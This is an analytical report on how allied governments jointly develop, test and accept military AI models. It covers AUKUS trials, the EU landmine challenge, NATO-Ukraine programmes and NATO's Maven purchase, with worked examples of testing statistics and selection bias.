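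Sharing a model also means that all three countries share its errors, a drawback the announcements don't mention. Suppose a model mistakes 5 per cent of civilian lorries for rocket launchers. If a second drone carries a separately trained model with the same error rate but unrelated mistakes, both models will misidentify only 0.25 per cent of the lorries. If both drones carry the same model and it repeats its mistakes, the second drone will catch none of them. Three national models cost more to build and test, but each can be used to check the others. A sensible compromise would be to share data and tests widely while keeping at least two different models in use for decisions about strikes.

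### The shared pipeline, step by step

Sablon said that each country used to build models from its own data for its own aircraft, but that the partners could now freely combine datasets, models, algorithms and vehicles. They do this through a shared pipeline, a fixed series of steps that turns new pictures into an updated model. Sablon called it a huge milestone to collect data, train, test and adapt to unexpected threats "in less than 10-hours at the edge".

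The governments have not published a breakdown of the ten hours. Sablon gave the figure just after describing a goal, so it isn't clear whether the teams completed the whole cycle routinely, did so only once or completed only part of it. The table uses invented times to show one way the cycle could work when a drone encounters an armoured vehicle that the model doesn't recognise.

| Step | What the team does | Hours |
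|---|---|---|
| Collect | Films the vehicle from several heights and angles | 2 |
| Label | Marks the vehicle in 2,000 pictures, with four people taking about 15 seconds per picture | 2 |
| Train | Adjusts the existing model, using the new pictures mixed with old ones | 1.5 |
| Test | Runs the new model on withheld pictures and in live flights | 4 |
| Deploy | Sends the model to each partner's drones and checks that they have loaded the right version | 0.5 |

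Retraining starts the cycle again. The drones return with pictures of what the new model missed or got wrong, and the team labels these pictures and adds them to the training set. If three countries label in a hurry under different rules, their labelling errors spread to all three countries' aircraft.

### What testing fits into ten hours

Four hours is plenty of time to repeat old tests. A computer that handles 20 pictures a second can run the new model on 10,000 stored pictures in less than ten minutes, so the team can check whether the model still recognises tanks.

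Testing the model on the new vehicle is much harder. If the model succeeds every time, showing a 95 per cent detection rate takes at least 59 passes, which a drone passing over the vehicle every four minutes could make in just under four hours. But 59 passes over one vehicle in one field are far from independent. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, they are equivalent to about two independent trials under the survey formula used earlier for sonar pictures. The team would need many vehicles, in different places and partly hidden in different ways, and it will rarely have them during an operation.

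Measuring the false alarm rate also takes time. If the model raises no false alarms in four hours of flying, the true rate could still be as high as one every 80 minutes, at 95 per cent confidence. Replaying 100 hours of old footage without a false alarm would lower that limit to one every 33 hours, but only for the kinds of ground in the footage. A ten-hour cycle also covers at most one day's light and weather.

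If the drone has enough computing power, the team can reduce the amount it has to prove by running the old and new models side by side and raising an alarm whenever either one does. The drone will then find every old target that the old model would have found, whatever the retraining did, so the testers can concentrate on the new target and the extra false alarms. They can also keep testing after the new model enters use and mark its alarms as provisional for a few days.

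Ten hours is long enough to find out whether an update has badly damaged a model, but usually too short to show that the model reliably recognises a new target. Commanders may still be right to use the update if the model only sends possible sightings to a human, but a partner that receives the update should be told how little testing it had.

### The later trials

After 2024 the series became larger and more maritime. Much of it was part of Maritime Big Play, the AUKUS programme for testing uncrewed systems at sea. An undated list from the Australian Department of Defence covers most of the trials up to July 2026 and can be used to separate those that tested AI models from those that mainly tested vehicles, weapons and communications.

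| Date and place | What the partners tested | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Jervis Bay and the US coast | Remote control of each other's uncrewed systems | Vehicles |
| July 2025, Australia, with Japan | Sending tasks by sound to a large underwater drone | Vehicles and communications |
| July 2025, Australia | Software that searches for submarines from a patrol aircraft | AI |
| July 2025, Shoalwater Bay, Australia | Air, land and sea systems against a mock amphibious landing | AI |
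| Late 2025, Australia's east coast | About 30 new systems, including a strike drone | Mostly vehicles and weapons |
| March 2026, Salisbury Plain | Drones and a shared command hub | Data sharing for AI-enabled systems |
| July 2026, Hawaii | An uncrewed boat and an underwater communications relay | Vehicles and communications |
| September 2026, British waters | Firing a torpedo from an underwater drone | Vehicle and weapon |
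| October 2026, off Southern California | Uncrewed and crewed systems, including software for underwater drones | Mostly autonomy and communications |

People in this field use terms such as "artificial intelligence" loosely. An American official said that the October 2024 experiments used "artificial intelligence and autonomous systems", according to US Indo-Pacific Command. The best-described result was that operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast and Americans controlled systems off Jervis Bay. That requires good communications and compatible software, but not a trained model. Janes reported that the exercise included 30 capabilities, among them Ghost Shark, a very large Australian underwater drone.

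The most interesting of the later trials for niche capabilities is the submarine search of July 2025. The three countries had jointly developed algorithms to analyse data from sonobuoys, floating sensors that an aircraft drops into the sea to listen for submarines. They ran the algorithms on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft for the first time during Exercise Talisman Sabre. The Australian government says the software lets forces locate and identify submarines more quickly than human operators could alone.

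But fast software can still mistake whales for submarines, and the government gave no figures for missed submarines or false contacts. All three countries fly the P-8A, so results should carry over between them better than they would between navies with different mine-hunting drones. Temperature layers and background noise still vary between seas and change how sound travels, so a model that works in the Coral Sea may do worse in the North Atlantic. Submarines are also expensive test targets, and even three allies can't easily arrange several hundred independent encounters.

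In the same exercise, at Shoalwater Bay, aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels carried the successors to the Project Convergence technology. A military headquarters directed them as they carried out surveillance and simulated strikes to detect, disrupt and delay a landing force. The official summary says this demonstrated the technology's potential, but doesn't say how many landing craft the models found.

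The trials of late 2025 focused more on equipment. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence tests cutting edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) reports that an Australian OWL-B attack drone struck a target at range, while Speartooth, a large underwater drone, carried experimental payloads. In Hawaii in July 2026, Australia contributed an uncrewed boat and an acoustic relay called Rock Lobster, and the Australian Department of Defence (2026) reported that Australian and American underwater communications worked together in the trial. Naval Today's *AUKUS partners test next-gen underwater surveillance tech* (2026) describes Exercise Lanternfish, in which the three navies also tested underwater technology that month.

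In October 2026 the partners moved to the waters off Southern California (Singsit, 2026, *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*). Two British companies showed software at what appears to be the same event. SEA's tool uses environmental data and acoustic models to predict how well underwater communications will work. DAS's software divides tasks among underwater drones so that they depend less on orders from a headquarters. *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes no exchange or retraining of a recognition model, so the latest event seems to have been less like the original AI trial than its official labels suggest.

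### What the governments have not published

The official accounts of Upavon, South Australia, Project Convergence and the two AI trials at Talisman Sabre contain no detection rates, false-alarm rates or counts of failed runs. They also leave out the criteria for success, so readers can't tell whether the partners set a standard beforehand or judged the results afterwards. They describe every trial as a success. The technology was new and the conditions were difficult, so probably either the tasks were easy or the announcements left out the failures.

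Dstl, Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group and the American laboratories presumably kept much fuller records. Their technical papers would be the best place to look for the missing figures, but defence laboratories share much of their work only with partner governments.

The governments could still publish quite a lot without helping an enemy. They could say how many separate vehicles and flights a trial used, whether anyone outside the development team judged the results, and whether the team set its criteria in advance. These details would not reveal which targets the model misses, and they would give other allies a rough idea of how far to trust the results.

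The public record also lacks each country's share of the costs. The UK Ministry of Defence said in 2023 that sharing AI and its data would reduce duplicated effort, the same saving described in the cost model for four navies. To check this, an outsider would need to know what each country paid and what it would have spent alone. The United States Studies Centre has called funding announcements for AUKUS technology opaque, with little cohesion between the three governments' budgets.

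The announcements describe the partners developing models together, applying shared test processes and flying the resulting models on different aircraft. The biggest gap is that they don't describe one government putting a model into service based on another's tests. Exchanging a model during a trial is much easier than that, because no one's life depends on it and everyone involved is watching.

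### From trials to service

In December 2023 the three defence ministers announced that AI and autonomy technologies from the trials would enter national programmes during 2024. But in August 2024 the British government still said the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven". The US Air Force Research Laboratory planned to release the map software from Project Convergence more widely, which would get at least one product to users.

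The first dedicated Pillar II project concerns payloads for underwater drones. Ocean News' *AUKUS Partners Announce Landmark Uncrewed Underwater Technology Project* reported that the first payloads should enter service by 2027 and that British forces will be able to use American and Australian ones. Payloads are not shared AI models, but the project has a stated service date and an intended user, details that have mostly not been made public for the recognition trials.

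Outside assessments of Pillar II have been fairly critical. Dean and Nason (2025) called it "a solution in search of a problem" because the partners had started from technologies instead of military needs. Two months later, Abraham Denmark and Charles Edel warned in a report for CSIS that its priorities were too broad and unfocused, according to The Strategist's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn’t focused*. Denmark was the senior American adviser on AUKUS at the time of the Upavon trial and had praised the trial as "a critical step". The two statements are compatible, since a trial can be a good first step even if the programme later lacks focus.

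The United States Studies Centre's *Impact and effort* (2026) was more positive about the progress so far. It recommended using fairly mature technology to meet specific needs, such as large numbers of cheap drones that can work together. *AUKUS Turns Five* (Edel, 2026), written for CSIS in September, concluded that the partnership had built the "scaffolding for deterrence" and now had to prove that the scaffolding could bear weight. That judgement covers all of AUKUS, including submarines, but it fits the AI trials well.

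In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver*, published in December 2026, Bryce Barros, a defence fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), argues that successful experiments do not by themselves deliver anything to military users. Barros proposes that the partners first agree on an operational problem, then check whether existing equipment or better interoperability would solve it, and direct experiments at whatever remains unsolved. Barros would judge success by performance against agreed requirements and by the time from an agreed need to the first fielding, rather than by the number of demonstrations.

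These are better measures than the ten-hour cycle. More than three and a half years have passed since Upavon, so even if the partners can update a model overnight, the delay evidently comes from another step. Time to fielding could be dangerous as the only measure, because the easiest way to shorten it is to test less. Combined with the performance requirement, it would reward partners for settling their test criteria early and reusing one another's evidence. A trial that leads a government to reject a bad model should also count as a success, even though no model is fielded.

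Some of the missing test arrangements may be coming. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes* (2026) described plans for shared command software and a common baseline for autonomous equipment, and UK Defence Journal's *AUKUS navies step up autonomous warfare push in 2026* reported that the programme also includes a joint resource for testing. *Australia's AUKUS Pillar II opportunity*, from the lobby group Business Council of Australia, proposed an AI testing "sandpit" as one of three projects that could start immediately. A permanent test set and simulator would probably do more for mutual reliance than another annual demonstration.

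### The UK-US partnership of September 2026

On 22 September 2026 the British government announced that Britain and the United States had started work on a separate AI and autonomy partnership. The Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce will work with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which took part in the AUKUS trial at Project Convergence. They aim to deliver "trusted, interoperable capabilities" faster, and the British government expects the work to help protect infrastructure, sea lanes and airspace.

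The UK Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) describes the partnership as building on AUKUS. It also reports that the two countries had fired a torpedo from Excalibur, a 12-metre British underwater drone, the week before. This was the first time either country had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed underwater vessel. The United States and Australia had jointly developed the torpedo, so all three AUKUS members contributed to the firing. However, the announcement presents it as a weapons milestone, not as a test of an AI model.

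The British government gave no budget or timetable for the partnership, and did not explain how the two sides would share tests. A two-country project should be easier to run than a three-country one because each release of data would need fewer approvals. But Australia isn't part of it. If the British and American offices build a common test set, Australian scientists who helped develop the earlier models may need permission from both governments to use it.

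## Multinational programmes in Europe, with Ukraine and in Asia

The AUKUS governments publicised their trials but released neither criteria nor scores. The European Union has been much more open about its methods, though not yet about its results. In June 2022, more than two years before the first trial, it published a detailed plan for measuring how well robots find landmines and home-made bombs. The European Defence Fund, which pays companies and research institutes from several countries to develop defence technology together, funds the work. The European Commission's *EDF Calls for Proposals 2026* offers €1 billion for work on 31 topics.

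### How a technological challenge works

The Fund runs contests called "technological challenges", in which it pays one team to organise the tests and several others to build competing systems. EUDIS's *Technological Challenges*, a guide from the EU's defence innovation scheme, compares the tests to a student's exams. Developers must not see the test data beforehand but should get it afterwards to study their mistakes. A challenge normally lasts four or five years, and the organisers repeat the tests under the same conditions to measure progress.

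Each team needs at least three organisations from three different countries, which can be EU members or Norway. A large institute may have one department organising and another competing, provided this doesn't bias the tests or give anyone early access to the data.

| Year of call | Task | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Finding landmines and home-made bombs | Four teams competing until late 2027 |
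| 2023 | Language technology | Three teams, selected in May 2024 |
| 2024 | Drone navigation; analysis of satellite images from several sources | Projects selected in April 2025 |
| 2025 | AI dialogue systems that protect privacy | Selection expected in spring 2026 |
| 2026 | Awareness of the battlefield from swarms of small robots and drones | €23 million planned for competitors and €7 million for organisers |

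For the landmine challenge, the Fund set aside €20 million for the competitors and €5 million for the organisers, so evaluation took a fifth of the budget. This looks like good value. If four teams had each spent €5 million on their own test programmes, they would have used up the competitors' entire budget, and nobody could have compared their results.

### The landmine challenge

Five institutes organise the landmine challenge under the name HiTDOC. Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, leads the group, with partners from France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain. The EU pays the whole estimated cost of €4,985,439.64 over 48 months, according to the European Commission's *HiTDOC* (2023). The four competing teams are AIDEDex, CONVOY, DeterMine and TICHE.

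The test plan is an annex to the European Commission's *Call for proposals EDF-2022-LS-RA-CHALLENGE* (2022). Each team brings a ground vehicle and at least one accompanying robot or drone, all with sensors. The organisers lay full-size working devices underground, on the surface and beside the track, each containing only a small charge or a smoke bomb. A pilot has to take the vehicle from a starting area to a target without setting one off, while software combines the sensor data and warns of possible devices.

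The pilots also make runs without the software. A buyer would probably learn most from comparing these with the assisted runs, because the difference shows how much the software helps a person who is already looking for bombs. The organisers need to vary the order of the runs, though, since a pilot who has already driven a track may remember where the bombs were.

Each field campaign takes a week, including three days of tests. Between campaigns, the organisers send all the teams the same recorded sensor data, and the teams return their software's results within a few days. These online tests are easy to repeat and show whether a change to the software helped. To keep them fair, the organisers hide the true positions of the devices in at least one test zone until the online test is over. They can also save some recordings for later years.

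| Task | Measure | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the target safely | Devices set off per kilometre of track | Field |
| Put devices on a map | Missed devices and false alarms per square kilometre | Field and online |
| Find devices in pictures | Missed devices and false alarms per picture | Online, optional |
| Identify the type, such as anti-tank or anti-personnel | Share of wrong answers | Field and online |
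| Estimate features, such as the size of the charge | Average percentage error | Field and online |

Under the plan, the organisers calculate the first score from the length of the recommended track, so a team can't improve it with a long detour through safe ground. In the field, they score type identification only on the devices a system detected, which could inflate the score of a system that finds only the easy ones. The online tests therefore add a second score that covers every device present.

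More seriously, the mapping score counts a missed bomb and a false alarm as one error each. Suppose two systems search a strip 1 kilometre long and 10 metres wide that contains ten bombs. One finds nine bombs and raises nine false alarms, while the other finds one bomb and raises one false alarm. Both make ten errors, or 1,000 per square kilometre, although the second would probably get its crew killed. The first score in the table would show this difference in the field, but the online tests have no equivalent. An army that uses the results should ask for separate counts of misses and false alarms.

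Three days of driving also can't prove that a system is safe. If a vehicle covers 6 kilometres without setting off a device, the true rate could still be as high as one device every 2 kilometres, at 95 per cent confidence. The trials are better suited to finding large differences between systems and showing developers what to fix.

The online tests rely partly on trust. The rules forbid teams from looking at the data until their software has processed it, but they have the data on their own computers for several days, so someone could mark the bombs by eye. The organisers could prevent this by running each team's software themselves, as a navy with a secret set of sonar pictures would.

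### What the challenge has produced so far

The first field trial took place in Sweden on 23–27 September 2024. *Research project HiTDOC*, a page from the German partner, Fraunhofer ICT, calls it very successful and says every team could test a system with a variety of sensors. The plan had treated this first trial as a rehearsal, after which the organisers might need to adjust their methods.

The second ran from 17 to 28 September 2025 in the Stockholm area, according to *HIDOC*, an entry on the research website of Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The academy belongs to two of the four competing teams. The rules don't appear to forbid this, but if both teams use the same software from the academy, they may share its blind spots.

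The plan includes at least two sites over the four years, some of them urban. The choice of later sites matters greatly to southern European armies, which may have to search dry ground or streets full of scrap metal.

No scores from either trial appear to be public. Each team may publish its own results, but the organisers need the European Commission's approval to publish a comparison. Outsiders could therefore see only the good results, since teams that did badly have no reason to publish theirs. The Commission could publish the scores without team names, which would at least show how good the technology is.

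The challenge deals with secrecy better than most arrangements in this field. By default, each team gives all its sensor data to the organisers and its competitors under a data management agreement. If a team withholds some data and its online scores differ significantly from its field scores, it has to analyse the difference. The other teams then learn something about how much the missing data matters, even if they never see it.

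No government has to accept the results. The call does not fund qualification, which shows that a design meets its requirements, or certification by a national authority. An army that wanted to buy one of the four systems would have to pay for both. But it would start with a large set of labelled recordings and a tested method. HiTDOC is also due to recommend standard test procedures at the end.

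The format would suit the mine-hunting model well, but only one of the four navies, the Dutch, could take part on normal terms. The Fund generally excludes organisations from outside the EU and Norway, or under outside control, unless their host government approves guarantees. It also rejects projects whose results another country could restrict, so a team that built its detector around an American sensor under US export controls might be ineligible. This rule protects European buyers from the licensing problems that AUKUS partners face, but it leaves out British and American test data.

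### When governments pay part of the bill

The Fund can pay the full cost of research, but it pays a smaller share as a project gets closer to a product. For a prototype, the basic rate is 20 per cent, and bonuses, such as one for including small companies, can raise it to 55 per cent. The Fund can cover up to 80 per cent of the cost of testing, qualification and certification. Governments and companies have to pay the rest. If a prototype costs €50 million and earns no bonus, five governments that split the remainder equally would pay €8 million each.

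National shares can also be very small. Under a predecessor of the Fund, the Estonian company Milrem Robotics led iMUGS, a project to develop a standard uncrewed ground vehicle with software that lets it drive autonomously and work in groups. The project cost €32.6 million, of which the EU paid €30.6 million. Belgium, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Latvia and Spain provided the other €2 million and set the requirements. The participating companies demonstrated the vehicles to military audiences in several of those countries.

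A government that has paid €8 million has more reason to buy the product, or at least to examine the test results, than one that has paid a few hundred thousand. But a high national share may also deter small states, which benefit most from a project like this. The Fund also requires the participating governments to agree on common technical specifications before it pays for a prototype, and this may matter more for testing. If the governments keep to those specifications, one set of tests can cover much of what each of them needs to know.

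### UNITE – Brave NATO

Ukraine can offer its partners conditions that no European test range can reproduce. On 26 November 2025, NATO and Ukraine launched UNITE – Brave NATO, a programme for companies that already have a working prototype. NCIA (2025) put the first round at €10 million and said the total could rise to €50 million. Half of the first round comes from NATO's assistance fund for Ukraine and half from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation.

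Every project needs a Ukrainian company and one from a NATO country. They find each other on a website that shares their contact details once both have expressed interest. The first round could support ten teams at the maximum grant of €1 million each, or 20 at half that. NATO and Ukraine judge the proposals together. The finalists then have their products tested in Ukraine, according to EDR Magazine's *Brave1 and NATO launch first round of UNITE program* (2026).

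The tests go through Test in Ukraine, a platform run by Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster. A foreign company can send its product with instructions, and Ukrainian forces try it and report back. The developer has less chance to influence the result than it would at a demonstration with its own engineers present. Neither side has published the criteria for passing.

The programme is meant to speed up innovation, but it has run behind schedule. NCIA expected bids in February 2026 and winners that spring. By March, Brave1 expected winners in the summer. Applications opened only in late July, with a first-stage deadline of 3 August, according to InternetUA's *Brave1 та НАТО виділяють до 1 млн євро на спільні оборонні розробки* (2026). Neither side appears to have announced winners by early December. A design proposed in 2025 might now face different drones.

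It's also unclear how much of the money will go to AI. Brave1's list of topics in March included autonomous guidance systems, along with jamming, high-altitude aircraft and defences against attack drones. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Стартував прийом заявок на першу спільну грантову програму UNITE* (2026), from the end of July, lists the other five topics but not guidance, possibly because NATO's money is restricted to non-lethal aid. Teams could still use AI in the remaining projects, for example to recognise an incoming drone.

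In June the Ukrainian government adopted common rules for joint grants, which cover UNITE and similar schemes with France, Germany, Lithuania and Norway (Алєксєєв (2026), in *Україна відкриває міжнародні грантові конкурси для defense tech*). This should reduce the paperwork for each new partner.

### The agreement between DIANA and Ukraine

On 29 October 2026, Ukraine and DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups, signed a memorandum on developing and testing technology together. It was DIANA's first such agreement with a country outside the alliance. The memorandum will help Ukrainian companies understand NATO's requirements and find places to test, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO and Ukraine deepen tech ties, citing lessons from wartime innovation* (2026). Tests can also take place in Ukraine.

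A catalogue may be the most useful part for assurance. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine and NATO DIANA sign a memorandum to deepen defense innovation cooperation* (2026) describes plans to list drones, jammers, radars and ground robots in a common format, with their readiness and test results, and to align the list with those of NATO members. A Danish buyer could then check the Ukrainian test results before paying for its own test.

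That can save a test only if the entries give the software version and the test conditions along with the score. They should also include attempts that ended without a known result, because in combat these can outnumber the recorded failures. The ministry expects extra funding for joint projects but gave no amount. In early December the memorandum was only five weeks old, so it had produced few results.

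NATO and Ukraine also run contests through a jointly staffed centre. In September, a Ukrainian AI targeting module came third among more than 60 entries in a contest on keeping enemy airfields out of use (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian AI targeting module placed third among 60-plus entries in NATO contest*). The result suggests that the judges found the idea promising, but a buyer would still need to know how often the module picks the right target.

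### What combat can and cannot show

Combat is the only test in which a real enemy tries to defeat the system. It combines jamming, decoys, bad weather and exhausted operators in ways that test planners may not have imagined. Ukrainian units also use far more drones than any trial could. If a guidance system fails whenever the enemy switches on a new jammer, the units will find out within days.

A reliable success rate is much harder to get from combat. Suppose a unit launches 200 drones with AI guidance. Video shows 90 hits and 50 misses, and the unit loses contact with the other 60 before they reach their targets. Leaving out the lost drones gives a success rate of 64 per cent. But if all 60 missed, the true rate is 45 per cent, and if all 60 hit, it is 75 per cent. More launches won't narrow that range unless someone finds out what happened to the lost drones.

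Comparisons between systems can be even more misleading, because soldiers don't choose their equipment at random. In this invented example, AI guidance is better than manual control in both light and heavy jamming.

| | Hit rate in light jamming | Hit rate in heavy jamming | Share of flights in heavy jamming | Overall hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI guidance | 80% | 50% | 90% | 53% |
| Manual control | 70% | 20% | 10% | 65% |

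The AI looks worse overall because the unit saves it for the hardest missions. Someone who saw only the last column would buy the wrong system. A new system can also look better than it is if a unit gives it to its best pilots.

Combat records are likely to understate the two kinds of error that lawyers and commanders most need to know about. If a model misses a hidden tank, nobody marks the picture as a mistake, so the tank never enters the record. If a drone strikes a civilian car that its software mistook for a military vehicle, the unit may never be able to visit the site and check.

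Ukraine could get much better evidence at little cost by randomly assigning one of two versions of the guidance software to each drone in a batch. Units would fly the drones as usual and log every launch, including those with no known result. Because chance would decide which version flew each mission, differences in weather, targets and pilots would even out between the versions over a few hundred flights. Random assignment would be hard to justify if commanders already knew that one version was more dangerous to civilians or to their own troops, but developers often don't know which of two updates is better.

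Combat evidence is most convincing when it shows that a system fails. A system that repeatedly fails against Russian jamming has a real weakness, but one that succeeded last spring may not succeed again.

### Asia: uncrewed aircraft and disaster relief

American cooperation on military AI in Asia has mostly been bilateral research. In December 2023, the United States and Japan announced joint research on AI for uncrewed aircraft that could fly alongside Japan's next fighter. The US Air Force's research laboratory and Japan's defence acquisition agency are the main partners. They don't appear to have published a budget split, a test method or any results.

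Testing could become complicated because Japan is developing the fighter, due in service in 2035, with Britain and Italy. An AI pilot from the American project would have to exchange data with an aircraft the United States is not helping to design, so a realistic joint test might need permission from all four governments. Japan and the United States have had an agreement on sharing test facilities since March 2024, which should help with their part of the work.

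Cooperation with Singapore started with an easier subject, AI for humanitarian assistance and disaster relief. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency agreed in June 2019 to work on it together. A model for this purpose might find flooded roads or collapsed buildings in aerial images.

Disaster relief was a sensible place to begin because pictures of a flood are less secret than pictures of a battlefield, and both countries' forces help after disasters in the region. Stanley-Lockman argued that early successes of this kind could build good will for harder projects. Results are also easier to check than in combat, because people can visit a damaged street afterwards and see what the model got right and what it missed.

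The public outcome is disappointing, though, as neither government seems to have announced a jointly developed model in service or published the results of a joint test. The Pentagon merged its AI centre into a new office in 2022. Officials may have learned a lot from one another, and Singapore later joined the American-led AI Partnership for Defense, but good relations are hard to measure and don't give other allies evidence about a model.

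### Buying one product together

In March 2025, NATO's communications agency bought Maven Smart System NATO from the American company Palantir for use in the alliance's operational command, rather than developing a tool itself. NATO said that going from a requirement to a purchase took only six months. The landmine challenge, by contrast, will take four years and is not meant to produce a finished product.

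Buying a system in common avoids several problems of joint development. Everyone in the command uses the same software, so one test of an update can serve officers from all 32 countries, and nobody has to combine parts from different states. The American armed forces had already used versions of Maven for years, and NATO could draw on their experience, although American data, networks and procedures differ from its own.

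Most of the known testing came after the purchase, in the 2025 and 2026 exercises. NATO has not published the price or a pre-purchase test report. It may well have tested more than it announced, but six months is a short time to define a requirement, negotiate a contract and run demanding trials. Starting with exercises was reasonable for a tool that presents information to staff officers.

The terms on which member states can inspect the system are also secret, so the public doesn't know whether a Dutch or Polish tester may see scores for each version, test the system on pictures with known answers or learn which failures Palantir has recorded. Competitors in the landmine challenge share their sensor data by default. A customer gets only what the contract provides, and a single supplier whose product is already in use has little reason to offer more.

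Governments could combine the two approaches. Before a common purchase, they could pay an independent team to test rival products on data that no supplier has seen, with every participating government entitled to the full results. They could then buy the winner and keep the test set to check its updates. Even if this had added three or four months to NATO's purchase of Maven, the purchase would still have taken less than a year.

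| Programme | Who pays | Who builds | Who tests | Who accepts the results | Delivered by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU landmine challenge | The EU | Four multinational teams | Five institutes from five countries | No government is bound to | At least two field trials; no public scores |
| iMUGS | The EU, with a small share from seven states | Companies led by Milrem Robotics | The companies, in demonstrations for armed forces | Each government, if it buys | Demonstration vehicles |
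| UNITE – Brave NATO | NATO and Ukraine, half each | Pairs of Ukrainian and allied companies | Ukrainian forces, through Brave1 | NATO and Ukraine choose the projects; each buyer decides for itself | A call for proposals; no announced winners |
| DIANA–Ukraine agreement | Not yet published | Ukrainian and allied companies | Sites in Ukraine and NATO countries | Each buyer | A signed memorandum |
| US–Japan uncrewed aircraft | Both governments; split not published | Government laboratories and their contractors | Not published | Each government | No public results |
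| US–Singapore disaster relief | Not published | Defence agencies of both countries | Not published | Each government | No public model or test results |
| Maven Smart System NATO | NATO | Palantir | NATO's command, in exercises | NATO, for its own command | A system in use |
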